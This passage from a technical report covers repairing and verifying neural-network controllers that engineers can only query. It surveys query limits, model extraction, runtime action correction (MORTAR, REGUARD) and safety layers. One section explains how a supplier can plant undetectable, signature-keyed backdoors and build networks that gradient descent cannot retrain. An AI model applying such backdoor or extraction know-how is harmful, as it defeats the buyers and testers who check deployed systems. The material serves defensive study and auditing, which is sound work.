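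These figures are for a single gradient at a single input, and a search usually takes many steps. An engineer with the weights can compute the whole gradient with one forward and one backward pass, however many inputs there are. The track robot has only 130 inputs because another network first compresses its camera image into 128 numbers, and the robot then adds its speed and turning rate. A tester can work with these 130 inputs instead of the full image only if the robot's software exposes the compressed numbers.

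Another way to save queries is to nudge all the inputs at once in a random direction and use two queries to measure the slope along it. But the slope along one direction reveals little about the slopes along others, so the number of directions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs.

In a closed loop, the engineer may want to know how a sensor error affects the robustness score of a whole run. The cruise controller makes 50 decisions in the five-second test and reads five numbers each time, so estimating one gradient means nudging 250 readings and takes 500 runs, two per reading. The runs also have to be repeatable, because random variation can easily hide the effect of a small nudge. In some of the weight-editing experiments, the same robot controller succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next from the same start.

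None of this gives a gradient with respect to the weights, which retraining uses. The same formula would work in principle. Raising w1 in the toy controller from 1 to 1.01 changes the command at x = 0.4 from 0.6 to 0.606, so the slope is 0.006/0.01 = 0.6. But queries change only x, and the engineer needs write access to run the controller with a different w1.

### One function, many sets of weights

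The engineer can't work out the weights from the outputs and calculate the gradient that way, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. The four networks below all brake at exactly 1 − x up to a distance of 1 and at 0 beyond it, so the engineer can't tell them apart by querying them. The last two columns show what happens if the engineer sets the last layer of each one to (1.6, −1.2, 0), the repair that worked earlier.

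| Network | h1 | h2 | Original (w1, w2, b) | After the edit, x = 0 | After the edit, x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy controller | ReLU(1 − x) | ReLU(0.5 − x) | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Units swapped | ReLU(0.5 − x) | ReLU(1 − x) | (0, 1, 0) | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| h1 doubled, w1 halved | ReLU(2 − 2x) | ReLU(0.5 − x) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 2.60 | 1.60 |
| Different idle unit | ReLU(1 − x) | ReLU(0.7 − x) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.76 | 0.56 |

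The edit repairs only the toy controller. After the same edit, the version with swapped units outputs a negative brake command, and the version with h1 doubled outputs one far above the cap of 1. At x = 0.4, the slope of the output with respect to w1 also differs, at 0.6 in the toy controller and 1.2 in the version with h1 doubled. Search-based repair would also target different weights, because the active weight is w1 in the toy controller and w2 in the swapped version.

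The version with a different idle unit is the hardest case. An engineer who made enough queries would see the output bend at x = 1 and could infer that some unit switches there. But the second unit has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the output. Queries therefore can't show whether it switches at 0.5 or 0.7, and the repair depends on knowing which.

Larger networks have far more sets of weights that compute the same function. Reordering the units within each of the cruise controller's five 20-unit layers gives more than 10⁹¹ of them, and rescaling units gives infinitely many more. In Bench the Weights, Faro and colleagues' instructions for planting a fault therefore require that undoing it recover either the original weights or an equivalent set.

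Outputs can show that the toy controller brakes too weakly between 0.2 and 0.5, but not which weight is at fault. Locating the fault isn't easy even with access to the weights. *PRUNE* describes fault localisation as harder in neural networks than in ordinary programs.

### Weights without inputs and outputs

The opposite restriction, having the weights but no data to run them on, also causes problems. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra had to repair an image classifier with 327,628 parameters after faulty training had left it unable to name some animal breeds. Astra received the damaged weights and a full description of the faulty training, but no photographs.

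Astra could often work out what kind of correction the weights needed, but without photographs it couldn't measure how large the correction should be. It estimated the size from statistics of the weights and usually made the correction too small. After eight rounds of faulty training, its repairs left the six forgotten breeds an average of 29.9 percentage points below their level in the healthy network. An engineer who can read a controller's weights but can't run it would probably have the same difficulty. Even a few queries could help set the size of the correction.

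### Nowhere to install the fix

Black-box access makes the earlier repair steps slower or less precise, but it makes changing the network's weights impossible. The engineer with the sealed toy controller could have a complete list of corrections, for example an output of 0.8 instead of 0.6 at a distance of 0.4, but only someone with permission to edit the network could apply them.

The engineer could train a new network to copy the sealed one, with the corrections included, but would still need permission to install it in place of the old one. Correcting the commands after they leave the sealed unit, as MORTAR does, requires control over the connection between the controller and the brakes, but not over the network.

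Queries alone are enough for a proof only for grid-based controllers like those that BBReach verifies, and the proof holds only for the version that the verifier queried. The supplier would have to disclose the grid and report every later change.

### Where controllers are sealed

Calling a controller a "black box" doesn't specify who lacks access, which often determines what repairs are possible. When a carmaker buys a braking unit from a supplier, the supplier can usually read the weights and retrain the network. The carmaker can send the supplier the failing cases and ask for an update, much as the regulator does in ROVER. Repair then depends on the contract and on whether the supplier is still in business and willing to help.

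With certified firmware, the built-in software of a device, the difficulty can be installing a repair rather than making one. The owner may have every weight, and can then compute gradients, localise the fault and repair a copy of the network, with a proof. But if a regulator has approved one particular version, installing the repaired one may require a new approval. Some hardware can't accept updates at all.

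A company that uses a model on someone else's servers can't normally read or edit the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* classifies a business that deploys another company's model as having grey-box access, because it has logs of inputs, outputs and the system's actions. An outside investigator who arrives after an accident typically has less access. A controller's logs are valuable because they record the inputs it received before a failure.

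Remote access also restricts testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that query rate limits can leave outside evaluators with too few results for statistical significance. They add that safeguards around a deployed model can hide the model's own capabilities. Similarly, if a filter corrected a robot's commands before the tester saw them, it would hide the network's own faults.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes AI companies as becoming more restrictive about their data and model designs as competition grows, although some still publish their models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers still decide what access outsiders get to the most advanced models, and they often allow only queries.

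### What providers of robot models allow

Robot models now come with varying restrictions on access. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 has a reasoning model that plans tasks and action models that move the robot. In July, the company made the reasoning model available on its public developer platform, Google AI Studio, but offered the action models only to early-access partners (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The action models matter more for repair because they produce the motor commands. On 10 November, the company announced a newer action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable.

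One of the July models runs on the robot and is available only to trusted testers, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). Running a model locally doesn't automatically give the user permission to read or edit its weights. The model can still learn from new examples. Parada reports that adapting it to a new two-armed robot takes a few hours and typically fewer than 200 examples. The previous version could learn new tasks from 50 to 100 demonstrations, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

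The new model's success rate on one robot it had not seen before fine-tuning rose from 6.7% with the least data per task to 53.3% with the most. On another, it rose from 24.4% to 75.6%. These results show that users can change what such a model does without designing or editing its weights themselves. They don't show how well fine-tuning removes a dangerous habit or how much old behaviour it preserves, because they concern learning to use new robots.

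*Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, announced a test version of a service in which customers upload data, start fine-tuning on the company's computers and run the resulting model through a hosted connection. The company recommends that customers collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot and use the failures to decide what to collect next, which is almost the same loop as counterexample-guided repair. One early customer, Almond, spent four days on this loop and got a model that lets its robot smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. Some early users had trouble with their network connections, which is a safety concern if the robot has to wait for its next command.

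This kind of service considerably weakens the claim about black-box policies. A customer who can't see the weights can still find failures, supply the right actions and get back a changed controller. But the customer can't learn from the service which weights were at fault, or use methods such as ISAR that edit weights directly. Fine-tuning can also cause regressions, like the toy car's braking on an empty road, which can be found only by running new tests.

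Customers may also have to choose between better performance and access to the weights. Researchers could rewire idle units in π0.5 because they had its weights, but Physical Intelligence offers its newest models through the hosted service. A newer model computes a different function, so a customer who switches to it has to repeat the old safety tests, even if the fine-tuning data stays the same.

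For safety, Google DeepMind advises users of its on-device model to add separate low-level controllers that plan collision-free movements and limit force, along with safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware. Users can add these without reading or changing the model's weights.

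## How much can queries reveal about a controller's safety?

Suppose a supplier repairs the toy braking controller, giving it the weights (1.6, −1.2, 0), and delivers it in a sealed unit. An engineer who wants to check the repair can only enter distances and read the brake commands. For distances x up to 0.5, the command is 1 − 0.4x, so every command the engineer reads in that range is at least 0.8, as the specification requires. But no finite number of queries can show that the controller is safe unless the engineer knows something more about it.

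### A fault between the queries

To prove this, we can build an unsafe controller that gives the same answers. Add the following term to the output of the safe one:

−(c/δ)·[ ReLU(x − a + δ) − 2·ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ) ]

Below a − δ, all three ReLU units output 0. At x = a, the first outputs δ and the others output 0, so the command falls by c. Above a + δ, the bracket equals (x − a + δ) − 2(x − a) + (x − a − δ), which is 0. The term therefore adds a V-shaped dip of depth c and half-width δ to the output and changes nothing elsewhere.

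If the engineer tests the distances 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.5, a dip with a = 0.25, δ = 0.04 and c = 0.5 lowers the command at 0.25 from 0.9 to 0.4 without changing any test result. If the tests are more closely spaced, a narrower dip can still fit between them.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help. Whatever distances the engineer queries on the safe controller, an unsafe controller can have its dip between two of them. The unsafe controller gives the same answer to the first query, so the engineer picks the same second query, and so on to the end. The engineer reaches the same verdict on both and is wrong about one. Random queries aren't much better, since a thousand random distances in the braking range have at most a 4% chance of hitting a dip with a half-width of 0.00001.

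Real sensors have limited resolution, so in principle an engineer could try every input. A 16-bit distance sensor has only 65,536 readings, but five such sensors have about 10²⁴ combinations, which would take 38 million years to test at a billion queries per second.

The proof doesn't make such a dip likely. But anyone who rules one out is relying on something besides the answers.

### A limit on how fast the output can change

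The dip at 0.25 has a slope of 12.5, far steeper than the rest of the controller. An engineer who knew that the controller had a Lipschitz bound below 12.5 could rule out such a dip. A Lipschitz bound of L means that changing the input by r changes the output by at most L·r. With several inputs, r can be the largest change in any one of them, called the maximum norm of the change.

Suppose L is 1, every input runs from 0 to 1, and every query returns a command at least 0.1 above the safety limit. Then the command can't fall below the limit anywhere within 0.1 of a query. Each query covers a cube with sides of 0.2, so a grid with five points per axis, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, covers the whole input range.

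| Inputs | Queries needed | Time at ten queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Half a second |
| 5 | 3,125 | 5 minutes |
| 12 | 244,140,625 | 9 months |
| 130 | About 7 × 10⁹⁰ | Out of the question |

If every margin is exactly 0.1, no arrangement can use fewer cubes. With fewer, some point would lie more than 0.1 from every query. A controller whose margin shrinks by 1 for each unit of distance from the nearest query would obey the bound but fail at that point.

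The number of queries per axis is L divided by twice the margin, so a loose bound on the slope requires more queries. The repaired toy controller has a steepest slope of 1.6, but the quick method of adding up the sizes of its weights gives a bound of 2.8. A five-input controller with a bound of 2.8 would need 14 queries per axis, or 537,824 in total.

Smaller margins make a controller's safety harder to check with queries. The toy repair puts the command exactly on the limit at x = 0.5. With a bound of 1, queries cover smaller neighbourhoods the closer they are to that point, and they always leave a gap. A repair that aimed for 0.9 instead of 0.8 would be far easier to check.

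Queries can't establish the upper bound on how fast the controller's output changes. Two answers give only a minimum for how fast it changes between those two inputs, and if no query lands in the dip, the answers won't show how steep it is. Someone who has seen the weights has to supply the bound, and the engineer has to trust it.

For whole runs, the bound also has to account for the plant's dynamics. If the difference between two runs can grow by 10% at each step, it can grow 117-fold in 50 steps, so an engineer who tests starting states would need 587 per axis instead of 5.

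### Counting clean runs

Without a bound, the engineer can still estimate how often the controller fails. If it fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n runs without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean runs put the limit at 1%, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million clean runs. The original Car2D controller's 1,000 clean runs still allowed a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

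The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so a controller that reads camera images needs no more runs than the toy one. However, the result applies only to the conditions from which the engineer drew the runs. A dip with a half-width of 0.00001 takes up 0.004% of the braking range, so the failure rate is tiny if distances are evenly spread. But a car that had to brake at exactly that distance from its garage wall every evening would fail each time.

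Repeated repairs can also make the test less reliable. If 20 unsafe versions of a controller each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. An engineer who keeps repairing and retesting until a version passes therefore needs a stricter threshold.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of calculation into an acceptance test for buyers who receive a controller as a sealed program or a remote service. A run fails if the controller doesn't complete its task or exceeds a safety budget. The controller passes if the buyer can be 90% confident that its failure rate is at most 5%. That requires 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, 306 if ten fail, and 2,275 if a hundred fail.

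The experiment covered twelve controllers on three simulated robots, with 10,000 runs for each controller and noise setting. Without noise, only two controllers passed. The table shows four of the twelve. TRPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and its Lagrangian version also penalises unsafe behaviour during training.

| Controller | Task failures | Safety violations | Either | Upper limit on failure rate | Verdict |
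|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.46% | 99.78% | 99.88% | 99.94% | Fail |
| Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81% | 0% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Pass |
| Car, TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |
| Point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Pass |

The first controller did well at completing tasks but broke the safety budget almost every time, so a buyer who looked only at completed tasks would have missed the problem. The car's controller failed in fewer than 5% of its runs, but the margin was too small to show that its true failure rate was below 5%.

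Adding Gaussian noise of 5% strength to the point robot's sensor readings raised its failure rate from 2.87% to 38.89%, so it failed the test. The same noise in its actions raised the rate only to 3.10%. The robot still passed under an attack that kept each sensor error within a small fixed limit. GS and colleagues therefore map the noise levels at which a controller still passes, and tighten the threshold to account for testing several levels at once.

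Their guarantee about average reward is much weaker. The point robot's observed average was 21.7, but they could guarantee only that the true average exceeded −278, because the formula depends on the full range of possible rewards. They leave it to future work to use the results to improve a failing controller.

ROVER, the regulator's method described earlier, also relies on sampled runs, but only 100 per controller. After retraining, the car in the racing game obeyed the rule to stay on the track in 99 runs, up from 8. With one failure in 100 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence, and that failure was as severe as the worst one before retraining. The runs also used the same track and conditions, and differed only because the controller chose its actions partly at random. In the experiment with a small mobile robot, the retrained controller turned more often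 on a real floor than in simulation.

The average improvement was also smaller than Sakano and colleagues report. Their figure of 43.8% includes a gain of 53 percentage points for a rule that the robot obeyed in 9% of runs before retraining and 36% after. With the correct gain of 27 points, the average is 39.5 points.

### Copying the controller

An engineer who can't open the sealed unit could use queries to build a copy and repair that instead. The simplest way is to record the controller's commands for many inputs and train a new network to imitate them. The copy is useful for finding failures, as in the experiments by Fan and colleagues, because the engineer can search it using gradients and check each suspected failure with one query to the original.

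Queries can sometimes also recover the weights of a ReLU network. The output bends where a hidden unit switches on or off, and the change in slope shows how much that unit contributes. In the repaired toy controller, the slope is −0.4 below x = 0.5, −1.6 between 0.5 and 1, and 0 beyond 1. The slope changes by −1.2 at the first bend, which is w2, and by 1.6 at the second, which is w1. Queries usually can't separate a unit's incoming weight from its outgoing one, but a copy can compute the same function without knowing the two separately.

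*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) uses these bends and assumes that the network computes a different linear function on each side of every switching point. The original toy controller violates this assumption at x = 0.5, where a unit with a weight of 0 switches without causing a bend.

The later paper *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) proves that networks with one hidden layer, and many with two, can be recovered from queries in polynomial time. The weights must be in general position, meaning that they contain no special coincidences.

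*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) needs no such condition for networks with one hidden layer, but it guarantees only a small average error on inputs drawn from a bell curve. Leaving out a dip of depth 0.5 and half-width 0.00001 adds less than a millionth to the average squared error. A copy could therefore meet the guarantee without including the dip that the engineer needed to find.

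For deeper networks, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) presents an attack that in principle recovers an equivalent network of any depth and width. Its practical demonstration, on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units, recovered only the signs of the weights, not their sizes. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), recovering the sizes had worked in practice only on very shallow networks. That paper extends size recovery to much deeper ones.

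More recently, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes an attack that recovered classifiers with four and six hidden layers of 16 units, using only the labels they output. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of random inputs, but collecting the data took many queries. The attack also missed units that are never or almost never active. Missing these units has little effect on ordinary accuracy, but one that is active only in unusual situations could cause a rare failure. A controller's precise numerical outputs reveal more than labels do, although rounding can hide the slopes.

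Recovery depends on knowing something about the network, so it doesn't contradict the proof about the dip. An engineer who knows that the toy controller has two hidden units can rule out the dip, because the output of such a network bends at most twice and the dip would add three more bends. If the supplier is wrong or lying about the number of units, the proof applies again.

*Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) explains that a copy of a classifier can match the original on a test set without having the same weights, and that accurate estimates of the directions of the weights don't necessarily produce a useful classifier. Its experiments also needed privileged information about the original network to get started.

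A repaired copy is a new controller, so tests of the original don't count as tests of it. The copy may differ from the original on any input the engineer didn't query. In a closed loop, even a small difference can take the machine into states that the original seldom visited, where the engineer recorded few of its commands. The engineer has the copy's weights and can try to prove it safe, so there may be better evidence for the copy's safety than for the original's. But the proof wouldn't show that the original is safe unless the two agree everywhere, and queries can't establish that. Installing the copy would still require permission.

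### Faults that a supplier plants

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest supplier can hide a fault even from a buyer who tests thoroughly. The fault is a backdoor with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can control the output by slightly changing the input.

The theorem about query access holds for every training procedure, assuming that digital signatures exist that nobody can forge without the key and that the tester's computing time grows at most polynomially. Such signatures exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The supplier adds a component that treats part of the input as a message and part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the component determines the output. Otherwise, the original network runs as usual. Finding an input that triggers the component would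 require forging a signature. Someone who reads the weights might notice the component but still couldn't find such an input.

The input must be long enough to contain the signature. A camera image is easily long enough, but the cruise controller's five 32-bit readings total only 160 bits, which is shorter than standard signatures. The attacker would also need to control the sensor readings precisely.

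A stronger theorem hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of networks. These have one hidden layer of cosine units with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The proof makes three assumptions:

- At least one of two standard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, has no efficient solution even on a quantum computer.
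- The tester's computing time grows at most polynomially.
- Training leaves a small but not negligible gap between the network's scores and the boundary between its two answers.

The supplier tampers only with the random numbers used to set up the network. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random ReLU networks, based on a different hardness assumption. They present the result as a proof of concept and don't prove it for deep networks trained in the usual way.

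Their work also shows that retraining can fail even when no cryptography is involved. Any classifier built from units that output 0 or 1 has an equivalent version that gradient descent can't change, made of three copies of the network that vote on the answer. Changing any single weight affects at most one vote, which can't change the majority, so every gradient is zero. An engineer who could read the weights might recognise the three copies, but a customer of a fine-tuning service would see only that training had no effect.

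Cryptography cannot protect every planted fault. Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who act only through the training labels in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If training can learn the hidden trigger rule from those labels, a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. Kaneko's defender has the weights and examples of triggers, but the buyer of a sealed unit may have neither. The 2022 backdoors avoid this limit because the supplier plants them through the weights or the random numbers.

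### Removing a fault without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a way to remove backdoors using only queries. They work out the answer at one input from the answers at other, randomly chosen inputs. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs that you can't see.

On the toy controller's braking range, the repaired command follows a straight line except for the dip at 0.25, where a direct query returns 0.4. Queries at 0.35 and 0.45 return 0.86 and 0.82, and extending the line through these points back to 0.25 gives 0.90, the command without the dip. The engineer can do this without knowing that the dip exists, by repeating it with other random pairs and taking the median, which stays correct even if a few pairs hit the dip.

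This process magnifies small errors. If the two answers are wrong by 0.01 in opposite directions, the result is wrong by 0.03. The theorems therefore require the suspect model to be very accurate on most inputs. In the table, n is the number of inputs and δ is the largest error the user will accept.

| Correct behaviour | Distribution of inputs | Required accuracy of the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
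| Close to a linear function | Uniform over a bounded convex set | Within δ/(20n) on all but a small fraction of inputs |
| Close to a polynomial of degree d | Uniform over a bounded convex set | Within δ divided by a factor of order (nd²)^d, on all but a fraction below 1/(20d) |
| Close to a "Fourier-heavy" function | Uniform over all strings of n values, each 1 or −1 | Mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² |

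The correct behaviour must be as close to the simple function as the suspect model is to the correct behaviour. Fourier-heavy functions, such as shallow decision trees, are weighted sums of products of inputs in which every nonzero weight has a size of at least τ. For these functions, the method produces a complete clean model but needs some correctly labelled data. For linear functions and polynomials, it corrects one answer at a time and needs no such data. A refined method for linear functions also stops an attacker from biasing the average answer, but it needs labelled data and assumes that any noise in the correct labels is random and harmless.

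In all these theorems, the attacker can choose the model but not the correct behaviour or the distribution of inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such method can always beat learning from scratch. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the user cannot infer the answer they need from the answers at other inputs.

These conditions are hard to meet for a controller. With five inputs, a guarantee of 0.1 under the linear theorem requires accuracy to within 0.001 on nearly all inputs. Real driving doesn't produce uniformly distributed sensor readings, and few controllers should be linear over their whole range. The method also can't repair a common fault. The original toy controller brakes too weakly over 60% of its braking range, and its commands there lie on the line 1 − x, so extending the line through any two of them reproduces the same weak command.

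A simpler defence is to average the answers at nearby inputs. In the toy example, averaging over distances from 0.15 to 0.35 raises the command at the dip from 0.4 to 0.8, the required minimum. The 2022 work proves that averaging can protect against small changes to the input with little loss of accuracy, provided that the correct behaviour and the distribution of inputs are smooth. But an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of an input, as noted in the 2024 work, and the average is then wrong too.

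Both defences need several queries for every command. A cruise controller issues ten commands a second, so taking the median over 100 pairs of queries would require sending 2,000 queries a second to the sealed unit.

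## What can be corrected from outside the controller?

Suppose the engineer is not allowed to open the sealed braking unit but can insert a small circuit between it and the brakes. The circuit reads the distance x and the unit's command y, and outputs at least 0.8 whenever x is at most 0.5.

y′ = max(y, 0.8) if x ≤ 0.5, and y′ = y otherwise

The engineer can apply the rule without seeing the weights. Queries alone can't show that the sealed unit is safe, but every command that leaves the circuit meets the specification, whatever the unit computes. If the unit had the narrow dip at 0.25, the circuit would raise that command from 0.4 to 0.8, even if the engineer didn't know about the dip. This guarantee assumes only that the circuit works and reads the true distance.

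On the original toy controller, this rule makes the command drop from 0.8 to 0.49 just beyond x = 0.5, as the local patch did. The engineer can avoid the drop by letting the minimum taper off:

y′ = max( y, min(0.8, 2·(0.9 − x)) )

The car now brakes at 0.8 when x = 0.5 and at 0.2 when x = 0.8, and every command beyond 0.8 stays as it was.

An outside rule can also use a measurement that the controller never receives. The version with weights (1.6, −1.2, 0) let a car with an approach speed of 1.26 hit the obstacle because the network receives only the distance x. No edit to the weights could make it treat cars at different speeds differently at the same distance. A circuit that also reads the speed v can brake fully whenever the room to spare, x − v²/2, falls to 0.05. For the fast car, full braking begins at a distance of about 0.83, and the car stops 0.05 short of the obstacle. A car that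 arrives at a speed of 1 always has at least 0.15 to spare, so the circuit never interferes with it.

If the supplier has built the network and the brake into one unit, however, there is nowhere to put such a circuit.

### How MORTAR changes an action

For a robot arm that stacks cubes, nobody can write down in advance which joint movements will lead to success. MORTAR, the runtime action repair method by Wang and colleagues, learns to predict this from recorded runs:

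1. Run the controller many times while adding random noise to its actions.
2. Compute the robustness score of each run, and attach it to every state and action in that run.
3. Train a small neural network M to predict the score from a state and an action.
4. During operation, use M to score each action before the robot carries it out.
5. If the predicted score is below a threshold, look for a nearby action with a higher one.

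The noise is necessary because a well-trained controller rarely fails, so without it M would have few failures to learn from. In point reaching, where the arm moves its fingertip to a target, the noise cut one controller's success rate from 99% to 59%. For each task and controller, Wang and colleagues collected 5,000 runs of 300 steps, or 1.5 million labelled actions.

To collect this data, the engineer has to interfere with the actions, not just watch the deployed controller, and in the point-reaching example has to cause about 2,000 failures. Doing this on a real machine would be expensive or dangerous, so in practice the method needs a simulator.

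The labels are also crude. If the arm moves perfectly for 290 steps and then fumbles, all 300 actions get the failing score. The predictor can partly make up for this because similar good actions also appear in successful runs.

To correct an action a in state s, MORTAR looks for a change p that solves

minimise ( M(s, a + p) − ψ_max )²

subject to

ψ_thres ≤ M(s, a + p) ≤ ψ_max

A_min ≤ a + p ≤ A_max

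The threshold ψ_thres is 0 in the experiments. The upper value ψ_max is the average score in the training data plus two standard deviations. Wang and colleagues cap the score because the highest-scoring action might be so cautious that the robot never finishes its task. A_min and A_max keep the new action within the range of the actions in the data.

Solving this exactly would take too long, so MORTAR follows the gradient of M for at most three small steps and stops when the predicted score reaches the threshold. On the toy controller, a perfect predictor for distances up to 0.5 would be M = y − 0.8. At x = 0.4 the controller outputs 0.6, so M = −0.2. Two steps of 0.1 raise the command to 0.8 and the score to 0, and the search stops.

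MORTAR then multiplies the change by a step size, since sudden changes can make a robot unstable. If the step size were 0.5, the toy car would brake at 0.7, which is still too weak. The published algorithm doesn't check the reduced change against the predictor again, so the robot may carry out an action that M still rates as unsafe.

### What MORTAR gained

The experiments used a simulated robot arm, five tasks, and two controllers for each task, trained with the standard reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and TRPO. Three of the tasks also had a strict version with a smaller tolerance. In cube stacking, for example, the strict version allowed an error of 1.2 centimetres instead of 2.4. The table gives the success rates.

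| Task and rule | PPO, original | PPO, with MORTAR | TRPO, original | TRPO, with MORTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point reaching, standard | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Point reaching, strict | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Cube stacking, standard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cube stacking, strict | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Peg in hole | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Ball balancing, standard | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 or 1.00 |
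| Ball balancing, strict | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ball catching | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Ten of the sixteen results improved, by one to eight percentage points. In nine of the sixteen, the original controller already succeeded at least 97% of the time, which left little to gain. Across the other seven, MORTAR removed about 16% of the failures. The figures are averages over three random seeds, without error bars, so some of the smallest gains may be noise.

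The paper gives two success rates for MORTAR with the TRPO controller in standard ball balancing, 0.93 in the main comparison and 1.00 in a comparison of search algorithms. Its claim that MORTAR had the highest success rate in every standard test is consistent only with the 1.00 figure. If 0.93 is correct, MORTAR introduced failures into a controller that had practically none.

"Safety" in these experiments mostly means success at the task. For instance, the point-reaching rule requires only that the fingertip come close enough to the target at some moment. A run could satisfy it even if the arm knocked something over on the way.

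The predictors also learned only from scores under the standard rules. In cube stacking, an error of 2 centimetres breaks the strict rule but gives a positive score under the standard one. A threshold of 0 therefore does not prompt MORTAR to correct it. A higher threshold might have improved the results under the strict rules.

The predictors classified 83% to 94% of actions correctly on test data, but that data came from the noisy runs, in which failures were common. Suppose instead that a controller fails in 1% of its runs, and that a predictor correctly classifies about 90% of the actions from failing runs and 90% of those from successful ones. Out of 1,000 actions, it would flag 9 of the 10 from failing runs and 99 of the 990 from successful runs, so more than 90% of the corrections would change actions that didn't need correcting.

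The search can also exploit the predictor's errors. MORTAR borrowed its gradient steps from a technique for fooling neural networks, and the search can't distinguish a safer action from one that the predictor merely overrates. The peg-in-hole results suggest that this can happen. When Wang and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with Nelder–Mead, a standard search algorithm, the PPO controller's success rate fell from 0.82 to 0.74 with 3 iterations and to 0.68 with 100. More searching helped in other cases, such as strict cube stacking, where 100 iterations of Nelder–Mead raised the TRPO controller's success rate from 0.80 to 0.90, compared with 0.83 for MORTAR.

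MORTAR's advantage is speed. A robot that makes 60 decisions a second has 16.7 milliseconds for each. MORTAR increased the average computing time per step from 7.5 to 8.8 milliseconds, but Nelder–Mead with 100 iterations took 28.1 milliseconds, which is too slow.

Nothing guarantees that a corrected action is safe. Each predictor also works only for the task and controller that produced its training data, so the engineer has to collect new runs whenever the supplier updates the controller. MORTAR can't yet handle controllers that read camera images.

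### Corrections copied from better controllers

REGUARD, a more recent method for correcting a black-box controller's actions, does not rely on a predictor's gradient. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) applies it to three neural controllers for computer networks: Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video; Sage, which sets how fast a computer sends data; and Park, which assigns jobs to servers.

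REGUARD first searches for conditions e in which the controller does much worse than the best of several hand-written methods. The difference is called regret:

regret(e) = best score of the hand-written methods in e − the controller's score in e

Searching for high regret avoids conditions in which no method could have done well. In one case, occasional packet loss made Sage slow down so much that its throughput was 94% lower than that of a hand-written method on the same connection.

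REGUARD then compares the decisions of the controller and the better method, and labels each risky state "back off" or "push harder". It uses these labels to learn short if-then rules about the controller's inputs. When a rule matches during operation, REGUARD shifts Sage's action by a fixed amount in the labelled direction. Otherwise, it leaves the action unchanged. For Park, the rules instead limit which servers the controller may choose.

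The rules are readable enough to show what the controller does wrong. In one set of conditions, Park sent 97.3% of small jobs to slow servers while fast servers were idle.

The first round of rules closed 79% to 85% of the performance gap in the difficult conditions. It also improved performance in normal conditions, whereas retraining widened the gap there by a factor of up to 15 on Sage. After three rounds, Hè and colleagues searched again for the worst conditions. The average gap for the protected version of Sage was 3.8%, down from 63.8%. The rules added less than a millisecond to each of Sage's decisions.

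These gains are much larger than MORTAR's, but the problem is also easier because network engineers have decades of hand-written methods to copy from. At least one of those methods did well wherever the neural controller failed badly, whereas someone with a faulty robot arm seldom has a second controller that succeeds where the first fails. The scores also measure performance, so a bad correction might slow down a video rather than injure someone, as it could with a robot.

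### Safety layers

When the danger is a measurable quantity that must stay below a limit, a much simpler calculation may be enough. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a "safety layer" after the controller. It predicts a quantity c, such as a temperature or a position, one step ahead:

c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

A neural network computes g(s), which measures how strongly each part of the action affects c. If the prediction exceeds the limit C, the layer makes the smallest change that brings it back to the limit:

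λ = max( 0, ( c(s) + g(s)·a − C ) / ( g(s)·g(s) ) )

a′ = a − λ·g(s)

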